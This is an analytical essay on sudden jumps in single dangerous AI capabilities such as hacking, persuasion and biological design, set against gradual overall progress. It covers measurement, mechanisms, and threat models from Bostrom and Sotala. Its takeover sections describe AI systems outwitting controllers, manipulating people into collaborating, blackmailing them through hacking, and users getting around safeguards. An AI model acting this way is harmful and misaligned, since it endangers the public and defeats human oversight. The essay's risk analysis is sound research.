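# Sudden jumps in single dangerous AI capabilities while overall AI progress stays gradual

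## What a jump in one dangerous capability means and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are improving at many things at once, including writing software, solving mathematical problems and holding a conversation. Forecasters mostly ask how fast AI is progressing overall. A narrower question is how fast AI is gaining the few abilities that could do great harm, whether people misuse them or an AI system uses them against human wishes. The leading examples are hacking, persuasion and designing biological agents.

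One dangerous capability may suddenly improve faster than its trend while measures of overall AI ability stay near theirs. Such a break above trend in a single domain is a *local discontinuity*. *Continuous progress* follows its earlier trend without sudden breaks. A *general takeoff* is a rapid rise in AI ability across nearly all domains at once, and people call it fast when it leaves little time to respond.

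Could a jump in one dangerous capability create an acute risk without a general takeoff? And how would the strategic position of governments, companies and defenders differ from their position if all abilities surged together? The older debate about AI risk dealt mostly with general surges, and some of its vocabulary fits a single domain poorly.

### Speed, breaks and breadth

Discussions of AI takeoff often conflate how fast progress is, whether it departs from its past trend, and whether that departure is general or limited to particular capabilities. Knowing the answer to one of these questions helps very little in answering the others.

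In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration alone. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a definition that is easier to check in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

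Even Christiano's slow takeoff is much faster than ordinary economic growth. At 3% growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and a slow takeoff would reach that rate before speeding up further. Much of it would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence on how AI might develop, tested the rule against estimates of world output going back to prehistory. He looked for doublings of output that did not follow an earlier doubling lasting at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture. Records for those millennia are sparse, but a takeoff too abrupt for Christiano's definition would have no precedent in the past five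 thousand years of the data.

"Slow" here means something like "with warning", and the warning may be short. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The post discussed a model by Tom Davidson, who wrote a report on takeoff speed for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson defined takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Although his model is of a gradual takeoff, he thinks "slow" is the wrong word for it.

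A break is a departure from a field's earlier trend, so fast progress that stays on trend is not a break. A field that progressed slowly for decades and then made ten years' progress in one month would have broken its trend, even if it remained slow compared with computing.

World output is too coarse a measure to show how broad a jump is, and it can mislead even about AI in general. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years but hardly affect the total until shortly before it dominates, so gradual technological progress appears in the output figures as a sudden surge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the sudden-takeoff view, said in a published 2021 exchange with Christiano that he expects output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world.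 Even if that forecast is wrong, output is a poor measure of a jump in a single domain. A model that could break into most corporate networks would show up in economic statistics mainly through the damage it caused, mostly after the harm was done.

### Instruments that measure ability directly

Researchers who study one domain therefore test the ability itself, and most of the evidence comes from four kinds of measurement.

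An *index* combines a model's results on many standardised tests, called benchmarks, into one score. The best known index of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a modified version of the ECI method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks and calls the result the Cyber-ECI. Comparing a general index with a similarly built index for a single domain is about the closest thing available to a direct test for a local jump.

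A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A horizon of two hours at 50% means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean the model can work for two hours.

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, must find and complete a whole attack. Capture-the-flag challenges are simpler hacking tests in which the agent must find one hidden item in one target. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that even expert-level capture-the-flag challenges test only isolated skills, since real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines.

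*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI help than with the tools they already had. It is the only one of these measures that involves human participants, and it matters most when the concern is an amateur using a capable AI. AI companies also use the word in a separate sense, for productivity gains among their own staff.

### Time ahead of trend

With a score and a trend in hand, the size of a jump becomes a piece of arithmetic:

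time ahead of trend = (score − score the trend predicts for that date) ÷ (the trend's slope per year)

If an index has been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above that trend, the result arrived a third of a year, or four months, early. Expressing jumps in time lets readers compare them across otherwise unrelated scales.

Historians of technology can use the same calculation. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year when a new invention takes it to 800. The trend predicted 610, so the invention is 190 units, or 95 years, ahead. The same figure comes from counting the 200-unit gain as 100 years of progress and subtracting the five years that passed. Because elapsed time is subtracted, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity when a measure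 stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, since it has only returned to its trend.

Headlines tend not to subtract the progress expected in the time between two models. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than its predecessor had two months before. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* equates that gain to roughly six months of earlier progress, or 8.6 months on another reading of Anthropic's figures. Subtracting the two months that elapsed leaves a lead of between four and seven months over the earlier trend. Anthropic's own comparison, which a commenter quotes below the essay, falls inside that range. It put the model 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year, a lead of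 about five months.

The result of this formula depends on several choices, and the choice of slope distorts it most. Epoch AI found that the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A score five points above the trend line is a little over four months ahead at the faster rate and ten months ahead at the slower one, so anyone who wants a jump to look large has an incentive to use an older, slower trend.

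Scores are also noisy. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 on the general index, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. At 14 points a year, that interval covers four months of progress, so a lead of a month or two on this index may be noise.

When a quantity grows by doubling, the calculation needs a logarithm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, because this makes the curve nearly straight. A model with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling time ahead. This measure also depends on getting the trend right. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. A model with twice the predicted horizon would be eight months ahead on the first estimate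 and 4.7 months ahead on the second.

One high score may be a single step up, after which progress resumes at the old rate, or the start of a steeper trend. AI Impacts keeps its forecast after one surprising data point and starts a new trend after two in a row. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored only about a point above the old trend line. That makes a steeper trend less likely, though Opus 4.7 was the weaker of the two models and Mythos Preview had little time to speed up work on it.

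Determining whether a jump is local requires calculating how far ahead of trend the model is both in that domain and in general ability. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of trend on the Cyber-ECI, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. On Anthropic's general index, it is about five months ahead. The two indices use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the most discussed jump in a dangerous capability may have been partly a jump in general ability.

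Researchers also need to choose the domain carefully, because with enough benchmarks someone will always find one that jumped. AI Impacts excluded measures that a person could construct to contain a jump, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. Hacking is worth tracking because of what hackers can do, but a single hacking test chosen after the results came in is closer to one of these constructed measures.

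### Skill, score and effect

A jump can occur in a model's underlying skill, its measured score or its effect on the world, and any of these can change without the others. AI Impacts describes the same problem with the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed. Progress in ginning could mean cotton per minute in a perfect laboratory, cotton per worker per day in actual use, the cost of a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of gins in service. A new machine might greatly increase cotton per minute in the laboratory while the number of gins in service stays the same for years.

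Test scores most obviously fail to track skill when models score near the maximum. Two models can then look tied even if one is much better, which hides a real jump. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some observers judged Mythos Preview no better at hacking than its rival GPT-5.5. People can make the opposite mistake, and see a jump that didn't happen, when they infer skill from effects. The number of software flaws that companies report can rise sharply because they have begun to spend far more on looking for them, even if their models seem no better than before.

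A central disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about how gains in AI skill translate into effects on the world. Christiano holds that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already have changed the world a great deal. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first but denies that their effects must be proportionate. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but in his account only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, so a moderate gain in skill passed a threshold that mattered to users. He argues that a large gain can also have little effect. Cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour achieves little, in his view, because design is no longer what delays vaccines.

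His examples show that effects can change abruptly even when skill improves smoothly. He chose them to make a point, so they do not show how often this happens. A score seven months ahead of trend on a dangerous capability is evidence about skill, but the harm that skill could do also depends on facts about attackers and defenders that no benchmark measures.

### Past progress and the time to respond

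Whether seven months is a large jump depends on what it is compared with. One option is to compare it with past progress, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) does in its study of past jumps in technology. That study counts a jump as substantial if it is worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and as large if it is worth at least a hundred. Seven months is about a seventeenth of the lower threshold, so it would not appear in the study's tables.

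The other way to measure a jump is against the time defenders need to respond. Suppose the operators of a hospital network expect, from the trend, that AI systems will be able to break into it in twelve months. They start replacing the vulnerable equipment, which takes twelve months. If the ability arrives seven months early, the work is less than half done. If the remedy were a software update that takes two weeks, the same seven months would matter much less, provided somebody noticed the ability had arrived. Epoch AI similarly concludes that if hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would have to patch software flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

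This second measure is more useful for judging danger. An attacker's new ability does the same harm to an unprepared hospital whether it broke a trend or followed one. A break hurts people who planned around the trend, but steep progress that stays on trend can also outpace anyone whose equipment takes longer to replace than the next generation of models takes to arrive.

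## How steady general progress can produce a sudden change in one domain

Several mechanisms can make a single ability change quickly while general progress stays steady, and they give different amounts of warning. Some show up in test scores long before the ability jumps, while others can change what a model can do months after its release. The mechanism behind a sudden rise in hacking scores also affects whether the rise will continue and whether similar rises will occur in other domains.

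### Chains of steps

Many harmful tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. A hacker who wants to take over a company's network has to find a way in, gain more access and move from machine to machine. Suppose an AI agent completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent gets no second tries. Its chance of completing n steps in a row is then

success = pⁿ

If a task has 32 steps, an agent that is 90% reliable at each one finishes it about 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, at 97% it finishes 38%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Reliability per step rises by only nine percentage points, but the completion rate rises more than twentyfold.

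Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted a version of this model to METR's data on time horizons. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of skilled-human time, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model predicts an 80% time horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

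Ord's model also gives a rough estimate of how fast the change happens. Each time the time horizon doubles, the failure rate per step halves, and three halvings raise success on a 32-step task from 3% to about two thirds. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking tasks in February 2026, that takes about 14 months. Assuming a doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% success at a given task length about four years after reaching 50%. An attacker who needs only occasional success could therefore use such an agent years before a company would trust it with tasks of the same length.

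The assumption of a constant failure rate is probably too simple. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds, which would make success on very long tasks more common than his first model implied. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a horizon curve cannot establish this. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, a mixture of tasks can produce exactly the same curve even when the failure rate within each task is constant. Some tasks also don't depend on a long series of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same exponential formula to mathematical puzzles, but only as a starting point, because such puzzles often reward one correct insight more than a long derivation without errors.

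Retries change the numbers a great deal. The table gives the chance of completing 32 steps under three assumptions.

| Reliability per step | No retries | One retry at each step | Ten attempts at the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 88% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99% | over 99% |

An agent that completes each step 90% of the time can match one that does so 99% of the time without retries if it can retry each failed step once, provided it notices its mistakes and they do no lasting damage. In a real break-in, a failed step may alert the defender or crash the machine.

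The last column also assumes that separate attempts are independent, which they are not. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that fails at a task once will often fail again, so ten attacks on the same network are less likely to produce a success than the table suggests. Attacks on ten different networks would come closer to its figures.

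If the jump happens only because an attack requires a chain of successful steps, finished attacks should become common while reliability per step and the time horizon both stay on trend. Attacks with longer chains should become common later. A break from trend in the time horizon itself would need another explanation.

### Contests

Hacking and persuasion also involve an opponent, so success depends on the difference between two levels of skill. The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, turns such a difference into an expected score:

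expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is a player's rating advantage, and a draw counts as half a win. Equal players each have an expected score of 50%. An advantage of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

Some writers on AI risk use this curve to argue that danger can arrive suddenly even if intelligence rises gradually. They think the important question is whether an AI system can outwit the people trying to control it, and that steady gains would take it fairly quickly from winning sometimes to winning nearly always. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, has made a similar point about chess. He says chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for forty years, and that a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later.

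Those figures are inconsistent. A 90% expected score corresponds to an advantage of about 382 rating points and a 10% score to an equal disadvantage, so the computer has to gain about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years. Ten years of such progress would only have lowered the grandmaster's expected score from 90% to 34%.

A jump in 2007 may explain part of the difference. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) identifies a jump in chess programs' ratings that year worth a bit over five years of earlier progress, or about 250 points at 50 points a year. Ten years of ordinary progress would add 500 points, for a total of 750, almost enough for the reversal Jones describes. If his dates are right, chess may be a better example of a jump than of steady progress.

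A weaker form of the argument holds, because win rates change faster in the middle of the curve than at the ends. But how long the change takes depends on how fast one side gains on the other. For a win rate to fall from 90% to 10% in one year, the losing side would have to gain 763 points on the winning side. If attackers gained 50 points a year and defenders gained 30, the same fall in the defenders' win rate would take 38 years. The argument includes no such rates for hacking or persuasion, so we cannot use it to predict whether a change would take months or decades.

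Opponents also differ in strength. AI Impacts argues against the idea that AI systems will cross a single threshold when they begin to outcompete humans, because people vary widely in skill and the gap between human and machine varies by task. A hacking system would presumably defeat a small firm with outdated computers well before it could defeat a large bank. At 50 rating points a year, a system would take eight years to go from defeating one opponent to defeating another rated 400 points higher. Total damage would therefore rise more gradually than the success rate against any one opponent.

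AI Impacts gives a broader reason to doubt sudden gains in value, using guns as an example. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive. Value for money would therefore rise more smoothly, even if bullet speed jumped. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not claim to know how well the evidence supports it.

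The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities because it depends on people investing specifically to cross a threshold. Most AI companies have little commercial reason to make their models better at attacking hospitals. Criminals and military agencies do have a reason, but few of them train leading models. If companies reach the threshold as a side effect of other work, nobody has spent the large sum that would have offset the gain.

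If a sudden change happens because the AI is competing against opponents, its rating should stay on trend while its win rate rises, first against weak opponents and later against strong ones.

### Catch-up with general skill

A skill that improves smoothly can have sudden effects when a task involves a chain of steps or a contest against an opponent. In a catch-up jump, the skill itself rises above its earlier trend because general methods begin to work in a domain that had lagged behind.

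AI Impacts also excludes jumps in measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns in the world. That makes sense in a study of how technology normally progresses, but a dangerous AI capability can do harm even if developers weren't trying to improve it.

Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). The company says that it did not explicitly train the model for these skills, and that the same improvements make the model better at repairing software.

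A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181. Exploit writing appears to have been a lagging skill that caught up with related ones. But writing an exploit also takes a chain of steps, so the success rate can rise from near zero to a high level without a sudden jump in the underlying skill.

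There is also reason for caution about the account because outsiders cannot inspect the training, and a model not explicitly trained in hacking could still have practised closely related programming tasks. Hacking was also not a neglected subject. AISI had tracked it since 2023 and described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

General ability also rose faster than before. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the recent slope of the company's general index is 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier slope, depending on where the company placed the break. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances that human researchers made without significant help from AI. It has not published the details, although external reviewers received more information. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers a simpler explanation, that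 the model should be above trend because it is larger than its predecessors.

These explanations are compatible. A larger model that benefited from new research could have improved at almost everything and somewhat more at hacking. Catch-up would then account for only the difference between its leads on the hacking and general indices, which is about two months and well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

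A domain may also change suddenly when an AI system acquires the last skill it needs there. AI Impacts uses the example of a self-driving car, which has to be adequate at every part of driving before anyone lets it drive alone. By then it may be much better than people at one part, such as noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. Similarly, an AI system may already be much faster or more knowledgeable than a human attacker by the time it acquires the last skill needed for an attack.

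AI Impacts answers that people can usually combine their own skills with a machine's long before the machine can do the whole job, as drivers do when they use computers for navigation. This makes many jumps smaller, but it does not work for every skill. A human who has to approve each step cannot fully use a machine that works a thousand times faster, so some of the gain comes only with full automation.

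If catch-up caused the jump, other lagging domains that draw on the same general skills should improve too, and progress in the domain that jumped should slow to the general rate once the gap closes. If similar domains stay flat, targeted training is a better explanation.

### Developers' choices

Developers can also deliberately improve one skill during post-training, the stage in which they refine a model that has already gained broad knowledge from its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Developers can train the model further on examples from one field, such as radiological images. They can also reward it for solving problems correctly, a method suited to mathematics and code.

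The second method needs answers that can be checked quickly, which may make hacking easier to improve than other dangerous abilities. Carlini and colleagues chose to look for errors in how programs handle memory partly because automatic tools can confirm them. A biological experiment may take weeks to give a result, and it is hard to tell quickly whether an argument has changed someone's mind for good. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether recent gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence comes from. If the gains do not extend further, targeted training would be more likely to produce a jump in hacking than in biology.

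Developers can also suppress a skill, either by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data or by blocking requests that would use the skill. Both methods create a gap between what a model does and what it, or a similar model, could do. If the leading companies all filter their training data and a new company does not, the new company's model may look like a sudden advance even though the others could have built the same thing earlier. If a company relies on blocking, a user who gets around the block gains the whole skill at once.

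Such gaps may also close with little training data. Developers can train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues say that some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. If competitors obtain enough answers from a company's model, they could reproduce a skill that the company has restricted.

If developers' choices explain a jump, models with similar general scores but different developers should perform differently in that domain. The general scores need to be similar because a better model will often be better at hacking too. Testers also need a version of each model without safeguards, to tell whether it lacks a skill or is blocked from using it. Anthropic's System Card describes such a "helpful only" version, which the company uses in some of its own assessments.

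### Tools, prompting and spending

Sometimes a model already has a skill, and a new way of using the model brings it out. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models' performance jumped once people prompted them to work through the sum step by step, rather than improving only as the models grew.

The software around a model, which developers call *scaffolding*, can also cause a sudden change in one domain. It lets the model use tools, keep notes and plan over many steps. A model that answers one question at a time may be unable to complete an attack, but with memory and access to a computer, it can test its ideas and correct them.

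Spending also matters because it pays for more attempts. In one of Anthropic's searches for flaws in a widely used operating system, about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues note that the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain flaw, ten runs have a 1% chance of finding it and three thousand have a 95% chance, so the number of reported flaws can rise with spending alone.

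Testers can check for this mechanism by giving older models the same tools and budget as the new model. If the older models improve as much as the new one did, the tools or budget explain the jump. If they don't improve, training is the more likely cause, although some tools may only help a model that is already good enough to use them.

Unlike the other mechanisms, this one can act long after a model's release. Safety tests before release cover only the tools, prompts and budgets the testers tried. If someone later finds a better way to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, its developer cannot withdraw it.

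### Artefacts of scoring

A jump may also come from the way researchers score a test. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that many abilities of language models are "emergent", meaning they appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out both positions.

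Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer. As with a chain of steps, every part must be right for the whole to be right. If the model gets each digit right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole answer is correct 11% of the time. Raising the accuracy per digit to 95% increases that to 60%. The same improvement is a leap on a test that counts only perfect answers and a modest gain on one that counts correct digits.

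It is still unsettled whether anyone can predict sudden leaps in a single capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes the evidence for smooth progress measures as anecdotal and leaves open whether they faithfully track the abilities. Finding a smooth measure after an ability has appeared is also much easier than knowing beforehand which measure to watch. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still wrote that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. They reported that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are and cannot yet say whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

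Researchers who kept detailed records can test for a scoring artefact by rescoring the same runs with partial credit and seeing whether the jump disappears. They also need to check how many attempts were allowed. Epoch AI's list of hacking benchmarks includes some that allow one attempt and others that count a success if any of eight, twelve or sixteen attempts works. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time on a single attempt would pass a sixteen-attempt test 56% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

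An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one, because someone who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to shut down a power station has not shut it down. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to combine the parts of an attack into a complete chain. If harm requires the whole chain, a sudden rise in complete runs is a sudden rise in danger, even if the individual skills improved smoothly.

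Giving partial credit for steps completed can hide whether an agent can finish an attack. On a 32-step attack, an agent that always gets stuck after step 16 and an agent that finishes half its runs and fails the rest immediately both average 16 steps, but only the second can carry out the attack. Counting only complete runs understates the danger when an attacker can profit partway, for instance by stealing data, or when a human expert can supply the missing steps.

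Partial credit is more useful for forecasting. Suppose the agent from the start of this section stops at its first failure. As its reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, 97% and 99%, it completes on average about 9, 15, 20 and 27 of the 32 steps. At 90%, it finishes the whole chain only 3% of the time, so testers who count only complete runs might see no success in a few dozen attempts. If they counted steps instead, they could already see that it gets more than a quarter of the way on average, and could follow its progress from there.

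## Whether one dangerous capability is enough for a catastrophe

Whether a jump in one capability could cause a catastrophe is a separate question from how large the jump is or what caused it. Writers on AI risk mostly reached the first question by asking a larger one, whether an AI system could take over the world.

### Decisive and major advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives them as intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation covers persuasion, and technology research would cover biological design.

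Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A model that finds software flaws faster than any human expert does not qualify as long as the world's security teams, with their own AI tools, can together do more. He was interested in systems that could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates the main argument of his book as a series of premises, including that someone will probably develop a superintelligence, which outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest, and that some such system will probably gain a decisive advantage. This version of the argument gives little reason to worry about a system with one outstanding skill.

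Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), argued that this leaves out dangerous cases. People worry about a superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed for a takeover, so a system with only those abilities would deserve the same worry, even if it were poor at everything else. Sotala calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and focuses on three that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

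He also defined a lower threshold, a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By this he means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. To show why the term is needed, the full chapter, which appeared in Polish in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, gives the example of an AI system that destroys most of humanity and itself in the same attack. The system never dominates the world, so it never had a decisive advantage, but the result is still a catastrophe. Some defences may also be strong enough to prevent a takeover but too weak to prevent millions of deaths. A disaster on that scale could weaken the institutions that would have to deal with the next dangerous system.

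Sotala considers an AI system a catastrophic risk once its offensive ability in some key domain can overcome the defences there, whereas Bostrom compares the system's abilities with everyone else's combined. A domain's *danger threshold* is the level of ability at which serious harm becomes feasible, given the defences at the time. The threshold moves as defences improve or decay, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed benchmark score.

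An AI system might cross such a threshold without superhuman skill. Sotala points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. But that person's power comes from authority and warheads, and a strategic genius without launch authority could not do the same. The example therefore proves less than Sotala needs, because the dispute is about whether skill can make up for missing means.

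The reading-group summary quotes a related doubt about *Superintelligence* from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power, as a small increase in brain size did for humans. Davis replies that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. The same doubt applies to a large gain in a single skill.

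### The vulnerable-world hypothesis

Bostrom later made an argument that does not depend on superintelligence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He argues that governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and that people would have destroyed many cities.

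Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

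The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. That might not threaten civilisation, because most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead use the year to make a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. If an average person could easily make a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of people would each attack a city, so no one person would need to attack hundreds of them.

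A technology can also be dangerous when only a few governments have it. One of Bostrom's examples is an easy way to track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. If each side could then destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, both would have a reason to strike first. A jump in one military capability could therefore raise the risk of war even if it didn't help terrorists.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The examples are thought experiments. They show that one technology could in principle be enough for a catastrophe, but they are not evidence that hacking, persuasion or biological design by AI will be that technology.

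### The argument in three premises

Put together, these writings support an argument with three premises:

1. The harm a capability can do depends on its level relative to existing defences.
2. A single capability can rise quickly while general ability stays near its trend.
3. Defences adapt more slowly than that capability rises.

If all three conditions hold, a capability can become dangerous before defenders are ready, even while overall AI progress stays gradual. This leads to a catastrophe only if the domain allows harm on that scale and someone uses the capability.

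A small calculation shows how sensitive the risk can be. If attackers make n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attackers make ten independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. A better tool that raises each attempt's chance to 10% raises the overall chance to about 65%. A cheaper tool that leaves each attempt's chance at 1% but leads to a hundred attempts raises it almost as much, to about 63%. *AI and Cheap Weapons* focuses mostly on this effect of price, and predicts that AI systems that can help with weapons will spread as they get cheaper.

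The number of attempts depends on how many people are both able and willing to act. If a million people have the ability and one in 100,000 of them wants to use it, there are ten attempts. At the same rate, if ten million have the ability, there are a hundred.

As with repeated runs by one agent, the attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since many attackers would use the same model. In the extreme case, either all ten succeed or all ten fail, so the chance of any success stays at 10%. The expected number of successes is still one, because there is a 10% chance of ten successful attacks at once. This may be more worrying than independent attempts when many organisations share the same software.

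### Materials, access and intent

One objection to the argument is that attackers need more than skill. They also need materials, access to the target, a workable plan and the wish to do harm. A nuclear bomb, for example, takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons and says that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. A jump in AI systems' ability to design warheads would do little for someone who had neither material.

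A common argument is that one dangerous capability can be enough because humans can supply what the AI system lacks. A criminal can choose the targets for a hacking model, and a user with a laboratory can carry out a model's biological advice. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even human-level assistance could let non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Sotala adds that one crucial capability can help an AI system acquire others. A system skilled at manipulation could recruit collaborators, and one skilled at hacking could find compromising information for blackmail.

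Both sides have a point, because the effect of a single capability depends on how much the lack of it was holding attackers back. Suppose an attack has a technical part that succeeds 10% of the time, and everything else it needs comes together 10% of the time, independently. The attack then succeeds 1% of the time. An AI system that makes the technical part certain raises this to 10%, and further improvement in that skill can't raise it more because the other requirements are now the limit. If attackers could already do the technical part 80% of the time, the same AI system would raise overall success only from 8% to 10%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 57% to 65%.

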